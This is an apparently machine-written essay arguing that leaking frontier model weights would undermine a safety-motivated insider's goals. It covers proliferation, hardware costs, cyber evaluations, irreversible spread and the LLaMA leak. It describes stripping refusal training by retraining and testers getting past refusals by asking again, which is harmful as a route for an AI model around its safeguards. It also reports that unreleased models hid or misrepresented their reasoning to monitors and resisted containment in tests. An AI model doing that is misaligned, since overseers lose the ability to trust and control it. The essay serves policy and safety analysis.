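# Why leaking frontier model weights defeats the aims of a safety-motivated insider

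## Model weights, leaks and what a safety-motivated insider wants

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and leaking them means publishing them without authorisation. Leaks have become a topic in AI safety because some of the people who build the most capable systems believe those systems are dangerous, and a few of them have access to the weights. Such an insider might see publication as a warning to the world or as a public service. Whether it would work as either depends on the consequences, which can be assessed separately from the questions of law and loyalty that a leak also raises.

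### Weights and access

A large language model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings, called weights. The model receives text as a sequence of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's design takes up little space and often resembles published designs. Most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one of the same design is in the weights. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small corrections, first to improve the model's text prediction and later to make it do well on tasks and decline certain requests.

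The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Most publicly available frontier models are hosted, meaning they run only on computers belonging to the developer or its partners, and people use them over a network. The developer can therefore monitor use, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the service off. Refusal training, which conditions a model to decline certain requests, changes the weights, so a copy of the weights includes its effects but not the filters, monitoring and account bans that are part of the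 hosted service.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has deliberately published the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from a wholly private model to a wholly open one. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels let outsiders use the model through an app, use it through code, and adapt it on the developer's machines. Outsiders can download the weights starting at the fifth level, and the last two levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model without downloading its weights. Under structured access, a developer lets chosen people study or use a model on set conditions without giving them a copy.

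### What counts as a leak

Once the weights are public, a leak is much like a planned open release, but a developer who plans to publish can first filter dangerous material out of the training data, bring in auditors, and release the model to progressively larger groups. OpenAI, for example, tested versions of its gpt-oss models that it had retrained for harmful ends, and reported that even these fell short of its high-capability thresholds. An unreleased model can leak before its developer has done any of this work.

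Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, defends open-weight models by contrasting them with leaks. He argues that open-weight models are released after testing, and after models of similar ability have been available for some time as hosted services. He considers leaks the real danger, since one requires only "a single person with access and the wrong goals". He has a malicious or careless person in mind, but the point applies equally to someone with good goals, because the published file is the same.

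A leak causes far more proliferation, meaning growth in the number and variety of actors who hold a capability, than theft by one party. A state or rival company that stole a frontier model for advantage would have strong reason not to share it, so the theft would add one holder, while a leak adds an unknown number. But a theft can turn into a leak. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, an adversary who obtained weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale.

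Disclosing documents shares information about a model without sharing its capabilities. A regulator or journalist who reads an internal test report may learn that a model can break into computer networks, but nobody can use the report to break into one. This is probably the most important distinction for an insider whose purpose is to warn, since people use the word "leak" for releasing either documents or weights.

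The term "model theft" causes confusion because it is also used for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy much of its ability. Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, uses the term this way to describe what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined forces against in April 2026. Distillation needs only the outputs and doesn't transfer any weights.

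### What the insider wants

A safety-motivated insider is an employee or contractor who acts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, rather than for money, a rival or a state. The best public evidence of what worried employees want is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 at the start of August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said in an interview that they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

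The signers are a minority of the workforce. An early tally that thezvi reprints, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter shows fairly well what a safety-motivated insider's aims are. It doesn't discuss publishing weights, and it would be unfair to read sympathy for leaks into it.

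The plainest of these aims is more time. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security and strengthen oversight. The next is to have fewer reckless actors at the frontier. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he signed, said that competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. Wolfe also argued for public oversight. He wants democratic processes to decide the pace of development, and thinks they cannot do so while the public and policymakers lack information about what companies are training and using internally.

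Another aim, preventing a small group from seizing power through AI, is not in the letter but is common in the wider debate. Sanfilippo's greatest complaint is that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, are making hard choices for humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, one of those chief executives, has called it dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe, according to the Center for AI Safety's August 2026 newsletter issue, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

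By late November, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. These accounts of internal arguments are anonymous, but the companies' replies did little to contradict them. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that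 the company may hold back even if that hurts the company.

The models that frighten the staff are the ones they consider too dangerous to offer even as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. An insider who shares these fears and leaks the weights would release those models without those safeguards.

### Reasons such a person might give

There is still a case for leaking, and thoughtful people could hold it.

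The argument for leaking begins with the observation that governments respond more readily to events than to warnings. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Trump administration was jolted into acting as the industry's gatekeeper when Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Years of argument had not had that effect. An insider might conclude that no legislature could ignore a frontier model in everyone's hands, and that binding rules would follow. On this view, the harm from one leaked model is worth accepting to get controls on all the more dangerous ones after it.

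Someone who fears tyranny more than accidents would argue for publishing the weights. If the strongest models stay inside two or three companies, which use them for research and business that nobody else can match, those companies, or a government that controlled them, might acquire power that no election or court could check. Such concentration is no longer far-fetched, since Mills reports that some people see keeping frontier intelligence within the top companies as a solution to the safety problem. Publishing the weights would break the monopoly while others could still catch up.

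The remaining argument for a leak is that outsiders cannot verify a company's account of a model they cannot examine. If a model does conceal its reasoning, having more people examine it might help. Bengio and colleagues accept that open weights let more people study a model and test it for vulnerabilities, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone finds harmful flaws. An insider who thinks the safety team is too small, or management too eager to believe good news, could see a leak as the quickest way to get the model properly examined.

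Each argument for a leak appeals to something the insider wants. Regulation would allow more time and strengthen oversight, ending the monopoly would keep power dispersed, and outside research might make the next model safer. But none of the arguments gives a reason to expect fewer reckless actors. A leak can only increase the number of people who have the model, so it is justified only if its other benefits are large enough to make up for this.

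### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have been reported in 2026 either, though a developer might not know its weights had been stolen, or might not disclose it. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, involved a model that Meta was already sharing with researchers. No insider is known to have published an unreleased frontier model, so any forecast of the consequences has to rely on related cases.

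The incidents on record are of other kinds. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reports that OpenAI alleged in October 2026 that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) describes an engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. A group of outsiders gained unauthorised use of Mythos, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. But they used the model where it was hosted, and a developer can cut off that kind of access.

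These cases show that insiders at AI companies sometimes face accusations of abusing their access. They provide little evidence about conscience as a motive, because the two alleged thefts were for commercial gain and none of the cases involved giving a model to the public.

### A test case

No real leak fits this case, so the example here is hypothetical. An unreleased model has 3 trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). Its developer has a three-month lead over the nearest rival and a six-month lead over the best open-weight model. Two hundred people have access to the weights, and one of them, acting from the motives described above, publishes them.

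At one or two bytes per parameter, the file is 3 to 6 terabytes, in line with the "few TBs" that antirez expects of closed models. The six-month gap is somewhat generous to the leaker, because Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were somewhat less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and a leak gives away less when the gap is smaller. The leak should be judged by its marginal effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have become available anyway. If open-weight developers keep up their pace and continue publishing, anyone could download a model of this ability six months later without a leak. The leak makes one available six months sooner, without the testing and preparation that might have come before a planned release.

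The number of people with access matters because any one of the 200 can publish the weights alone. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of deciding to do so over a year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At one in ten thousand, it is about 2%. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, since colleagues talk and share the same fears. Still, the argument for leaking deserves scrutiny even if nearly everyone with access rejects it, because a single person who accepts it can make the model public.

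Someone who has to judge this leak needs answers to these questions:

1. What would the published model enable people to do, and which people?
2. Could the developer or a government reverse the leak if it went badly?
3. Would rival developers slow down or speed up?
4. How does a leak compare with delay-oriented disruption, meaning any act that slows or halts a project without giving its capability to others?
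5. Would governments respond with the regulation that the insider hopes for?
6. Would a leak end a dangerous monopoly, or leave power with whoever has the most computing hardware?
7. Would outside researchers learn enough from the weights to justify publishing them, when structured access might teach them much the same?

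## What a leaked model gives, and to whom

A leak releases the weights of one finished model, and an expert can work out much of the model's design from them. The developer keeps its training data, training code, records of failed experiments, staff, computers and whatever model it is training next.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post listing possible motives for theft, Banerjee concludes that weights alone teach a rival little about AI research. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its company's internal documents, since a thief might extract trade secrets by asking for them. One reader of the post doubted that this would work, because today's models have probably never seen a description of the methods used to train them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the social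 enterprise Concordia AI, also points out that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the data and code.

The recipient can therefore run the model, adapt it and train other models on its outputs, but can't produce its successor without most of what the developer still has. The weights are enough for misuse. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model that can find a way in, and doesn't need the training code.

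### The hardware it needs

Large models run on accelerators, specialised chips that mostly come from Nvidia, and to run at a useful speed the weights normally have to fit in the accelerators' own memory. A weight stored at 8 bits takes up one byte and a weight stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. The 3-trillion-parameter model in the test case therefore needs 3,000 gigabytes at 8 bits or 1,500 at 4 bits. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the usual server contains eight of them. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median rental price of $9.32 per B300 per hour in November 2026, which leads to these figures:

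| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | B300s needed to hold them | B300s in whole servers | Rent per hour | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 GB | 11 | 16 | $149 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 1,500 GB | 6 | 8 | $75 | $12,500 |

Rental prices change quickly. By 28 November the B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the weekly bills are about $29,000 and $14,600.

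Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, provides a check on this arithmetic. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, its file would be 1,400 gigabytes. The real file is about 1,560. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) attributes the difference to the developer storing different parts of the model in different number formats. The same ratio would raise the test case from 1,500 to about 1,670 gigabytes. That would still fit on one server of eight B300s, which has 2,304 gigabytes in all, with room for the working memory a running model needs for the text it is processing. This agrees with vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a hardware guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, which lists a minimum of eight accelerators of the B300's generation or sixteen of the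 older H200.

A small group running such a model on its own rented servers would pay more than four times the commercial rate, at least at the speeds measured by the cloud company Lambda. Lambda tested Kimi K3 on sixteen B200s, which have less memory than B300s. Serving 32 requests at once, the chips produced about 298 tokens (words or word fragments) per second in total, or roughly nine per request. At Sarı's median price, those sixteen chips cost $128 an hour. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and at those prices an hour of the same work would cost about $29. The extra cost puts off casual users but is only a nuisance to someone with a serious purpose.

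### Who could run it, and when

Only some actors could run the test-case model within days of a leak: rival developers, cloud companies, governments with data centres, a few well-equipped universities, and any group that has competent engineers and can spend $12,500 to $25,000 a week, which would include some criminal groups. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because of the computing power and expertise involved. GPU supply is another obstacle. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings, although an unconfirmed listing may still have stock.

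Kimi K3 became usable quickly. Google Cloud announced support from the day of release, and the cloud company Hyperstack had a working copy on 28 July, a day after the weights were due. But Moonshot had announced the date in advance, and vLLM's guide to running the model was ready before the weights came out. Nobody would have prepared software for a leaked model, and established cloud companies would have legal reasons to refuse to host it. The first users would be those able to do the engineering themselves. This would probably delay use of the model by some days or weeks, and it would be unwise to count on a longer delay.

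After that, the model can reach more people in several ways, the quickest of which is hosting. Once a company in any country offers the model over a network, a user needs only an account. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that the open weights of R1, released in January 2025, tied the price of access to the cost of renting accelerators, since no single vendor could set the price.

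Compressing a model reduces the cost of the hardware needed to run it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares one model at 8 and 4 bits on eleven benchmarks. The memory needed to serve it fell from 646 to 370 gigabytes, while the average score fell only from 78.95 to 78.19. Scores dropped by about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests and rose slightly on one coding test. The benchmarks use short questions, so they may understate how much compression hurts performance on long tasks. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* is a hobbyist proposal to reduce costs further by using old servers with ordinary memory. The proposal relies on Kimi K3 activating only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, and such a machine would still be slow.

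Distillation transfers all or much of the capability to much smaller models. People who distil a hosted model must pay for every answer and avoid being banned. With the weights, they could generate as much training material as their hardware allowed, including the model's reasoning, which hosted services often hide. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. That happened without any leak. It is fair to say, then, that in the test case dozens or hundreds of organisations could run the model early on, anyone with an account could use it once someone hosted it, and people with a good home computer might have something comparable within about a year.

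### Which safeguards survive

A leak removes the filters, monitoring and account bans of the hosted service at once, and the developer can no longer correct a weakness that somebody finds. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it, these options "are lost permanently" on release. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.)

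A leaked model keeps its refusal training, but this is weak protection against someone who can change the weights. AISI describes it as often easily reversible. Tse and colleagues say that even harmless retraining on commonly used data can erode it, so a user may remove it by accident. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and shared the altered copy, everyone else can download it.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them as an attacker might and tested the results. That test is among the best evidence of how much such a model would help an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports the results on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models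 were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Rival open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little to what people could already download, though OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Such a small gap would be far less reassuring if the developer considered the closed model too dangerous to release.

The 2026 tests of hacking ability did not require retraining the models. AISI gave open-weight models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when the task was to take a program apart to see how it works, but the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards were even less of an obstacle. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that they did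 not stop the model from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or attack a simulated network.

The joint study also helps show what a leak would add, because the testers measured the American closed models' full ability by switching off their system-level safeguards, which is how those models would run if they leaked. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Another exercise used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so neither result translates directly into success against a well-run company. But the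 gap between the strongest American models and Kimi K3 is roughly what a leak of one of the closed models would have added to publicly available hacking ability in July 2026.

### Why an unreleased model is worse

A developer that plans to publish weights can prepare for the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. An insider's leak would not allow even this short delay.

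An unreleased model may also have been built to rely on safeguards that a leak removes. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can accept more risk in a hosted model because restricted access and monitoring reduce the danger, and that anyone who intends to publish weights must set stricter limits before release. A company working on a hosted product has little reason to apply the stricter standard. It may have left dangerous biology in the training data and relied on filters to catch bad requests, and an early internal version may not have finished its refusal training. If testing is incomplete, even the developer won't fully know what the leaked model can do.

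A leaked model may also be more capable than anything on the market, whereas open-weight releases usually trail the best closed models. Banerjee considers unreleased models more valuable targets for this reason, particularly if they speed up AI research.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosted release does. An insider whose main fear is that AI systems will escape human control could take some comfort from this. But the evidence comes from models that developers thought fit to release, while the insiders in Mills' reporting feared models that had been hard to contain in the developers' own tests. Leaking such a model would put more copies in the hands of people with less experience of containing it, which is unlikely to reduce the danger those insiders feared.

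### Attackers and open models in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 open-weight models could do work that had recently required a specialist. The clearest demonstration is an experiment Epoch AI published on 29 October. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can appear there before users receive the update, and the fix gives clues to the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Epoch's researchers did this themselves, so the experiment shows what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how many have done it.

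Other costs are even lower. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also made less progress. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks it quite likely that people will be able to use a small version of GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws in real internet services with almost no human help. This is one programmer's forecast, but people with modest savings can run that model day and night.

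Defenders use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face employs people who can put a new model to work during an attack and most possible victims don't.

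### Would open models have caught up anyway?

One objection is that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the capability will soon be public anyway and a leak only makes it public sooner. The measurements give this argument considerable support.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of model ability. In points, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk from the six to nine months people had estimated to perhaps three to five. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Most recently, on 16 October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months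 behind on cyber tasks.

Some estimates are longer. CAISI, the American partner in the Kimi K3 study, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers had not seen, which helps because developers can tune a model to a well-known test. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public with private benchmarks, estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives about eight, which matches CAISI's figure, though this could be a coincidence. The six months in the test case fall within this range of four to eight.

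The gap also depends on how open-weight developers keep up, and some of them seem to have relied on closed models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and they spread their requests over many routes, bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used grey-market resellers to get around bans. The agencies belong to one side of a national rivalry, and the accused companies plainly have strong research of their own. If the accusation is even half true, open-weight models keep pace partly because their developers can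 copy closed ones.

This weakens the objection, because distillation can copy only what a hosted model will produce, and hosted models are designed not to produce exploits or weapons advice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on general benchmarks. If so, the public catches up slowest on the dangerous skills, and a leak would supply those immediately. GLM-5.3 is the best evidence against relying on this lag. Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and it then beat two leading American models at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark. Deliberate training can evidently supply what distillation leaves out, although GLM-5.3 was still half a year behind on Epoch's broader measure.

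The next open-weight models may also be late. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. An insider who counts on the public catching up by a certain month could easily be wrong.

### What defenders do with the months

The main reply to the objection is that defenders use the gap. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which those with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to "a limited group of critical industry partners", according to its announcement, quoted in Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was among the organisations with early access.

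Mozilla found 271 security flaws with the model's help and fixed them in a single release. It rated 180 of them as high severity, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, and one newly found bug had been in the code for 15 years. In April, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for directing them in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to update. Defenders need time to find and repair a flaw, and then more time for the repair to reach users.

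If Mythos had leaked in March, Mozilla could have used it too, but would have been searching for those 271 flaws at the same time as everyone who wanted to exploit them. A leak still lets defenders use the model, but it takes away the head start that restricted release gives them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that public access to the test-case model causes 100 units of harm a month if defenders have had no time with it, and that their work steadily lowers the rate to 40 after six months and further after that. Suppose also that selected defenders have the model during the six-month lead before an open-weight equivalent arrives. Without a leak, the harm begins when the equivalent arrives, at 40 units a month. With a leak, it begins six months earlier at 100 units a month and falls to 40 by the time the equivalent arrives. The rate is the same in both cases from then on, so the leak adds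 the 420 units of harm done in those six months.

Now suppose the developer keeps the model to itself and no defender gets to use it. Defenders then start from nothing whether the model leaks or becomes public later, and the harm declines in the same way from either date. The objection is nearly right here, provided the harm does eventually fade. It is also nearly right if the lead is short. With a lead of one month instead of six, the leak in the first version adds 95 units, which an insider might accept for some other benefit. The objection is completely right if the leaked model is no better at anything dangerous than models people can already download.

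The objection is weakest for dangers that preparation barely reduces. Software makers can release a patch in days, but there is no comparable fix for a new pathogen. If six months of work would leave the rate of harm at 100 units a month, the leak adds the full 600 units of harm whether or not anyone used the lead.

Insiders say the models that frighten them are dangerous and well ahead of public ones, so the last two ways the objection could hold are mostly ruled out. Secrecy is more plausible, since a company may well keep a model from all defenders. An insider who sees that happening has good reason to press for defenders to get access, which doesn't require giving the weights to everyone else.

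## Why a leak cannot be undone

The harm from a leak would matter less if someone could withdraw the model once things went badly, as the developer of a hosted model can. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not withdraw those copies.

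### Why nobody can recall the copies

A copy of a digital file is identical to the original. Copying leaves no trace in the file, so nobody can tell from one copy how many others exist. Tse and colleagues write that a developer whose weights are public cannot trace who uses them or connect a particular misuse to its source. The developer therefore doesn't know whom to ask for the file back.

Even with a list of everyone who held the weights, a recall would succeed only if every holder deleted every copy. If 1,000 people had downloaded the weights and each had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With 100 people, it would still be only 37%. Real holders would comply less often, and those who wanted the model for crime or espionage would comply least. Nobody could check whether holders who claimed to have deleted their copies were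 telling the truth.

A developer would probably start with takedown notices, which ask a website to remove a file, usually on copyright grounds. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But a notice works only on a host the developer can find, and a determined person can use a copy posted elsewhere or kept on a private disk.

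A court can order companies in its own country to delete leaked weights, but a foreign government that wanted a frontier model would have little reason to enforce the order. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

Modified copies are also harder to find. A website can automatically block exact copies of a known file, but compressing or retraining a model changes its weights, so the file no longer matches. A distilled model need not contain any of the original weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Investigators can't rely on a model's output to find it, either. Hosted services can put a hidden mark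 in their models' output, but Tse and colleagues note that people can run downloaded models without the marking and strip out marks built into the weights.

Repairing leaked copies is no easier than recalling them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues write that an open release has no "undo" function, that developers can't make users install a corrected version, and that malicious users have good reason to refuse one. After a leak, the developer would be in a worse position, because it could offer a correction only by publishing another set of weights.

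### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta's LLaMA is the one well-known case in which the weights of an important model became public without the developer's permission. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 as a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, a short account of the leak, reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested. Meta offered the weights to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied for them and agreed to a non-commercial licence. It approved applicants case by case, but everyone it approved received a copy to keep, so Meta depended on all of them to protect the weights.

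This arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central host to approach. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported soon afterwards that several such links were circulating. Someone had also proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page.

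Users also put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. A company spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, thought the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Takedowns tend to produce this result because they discourage people who respect the licence and have little effect on anyone else.

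People quickly built on LLaMA. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the models on ordinary computers. Developers still maintain it, and much of the software that people use to run models at home relies on it. Researchers at Stanford turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, then took it offline shortly after its release because it gave false answers and its costs were rising. They could do this because they hosted it. Other people used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches. The leak wasn't responsible for all of this, since Stanford's researchers were the sort of people Meta was approving for access.

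Three months later, in a US Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They wrote that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that centralising AI could entrench the largest companies. The senators put nine questions to Meta, including how many researchers it had approved, what risks it had assessed beforehand and what it had done to track the model's spread, including any takedown notices, but they did not ask it to get the weights back.

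Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach based on open science. Several experts told the outlet that the letter was a threat to open-source AI. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with publicly downloadable weights, and it continued to publish Llama models until April 2025. The leak may have made that choice easier, but it is hard to say by how much, because Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success.

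The LLaMA case is good evidence that a developer can't get leaked weights back, even when it acts within days. It is much weaker evidence about how harmful a leaked frontier model would be. Someone who favours leaking could reasonably cite the fact that LLaMA did little visible harm, but it was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and companies were already offering stronger ones as hosted services when it leaked. CyberScoop quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warning that each additional model in circulation meant "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous feature in it.

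### Two hosted models that stayed under control

Anthropic had two incidents in 2026 that would have gone very differently if outsiders had held the weights.

In the more dramatic case, Anthropic switched off its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow fault was no reason to recall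 a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

The fault was a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. It got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also reports that the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations on 26 June, and that Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) concluded that the intervention had not changed the market for frontier models.

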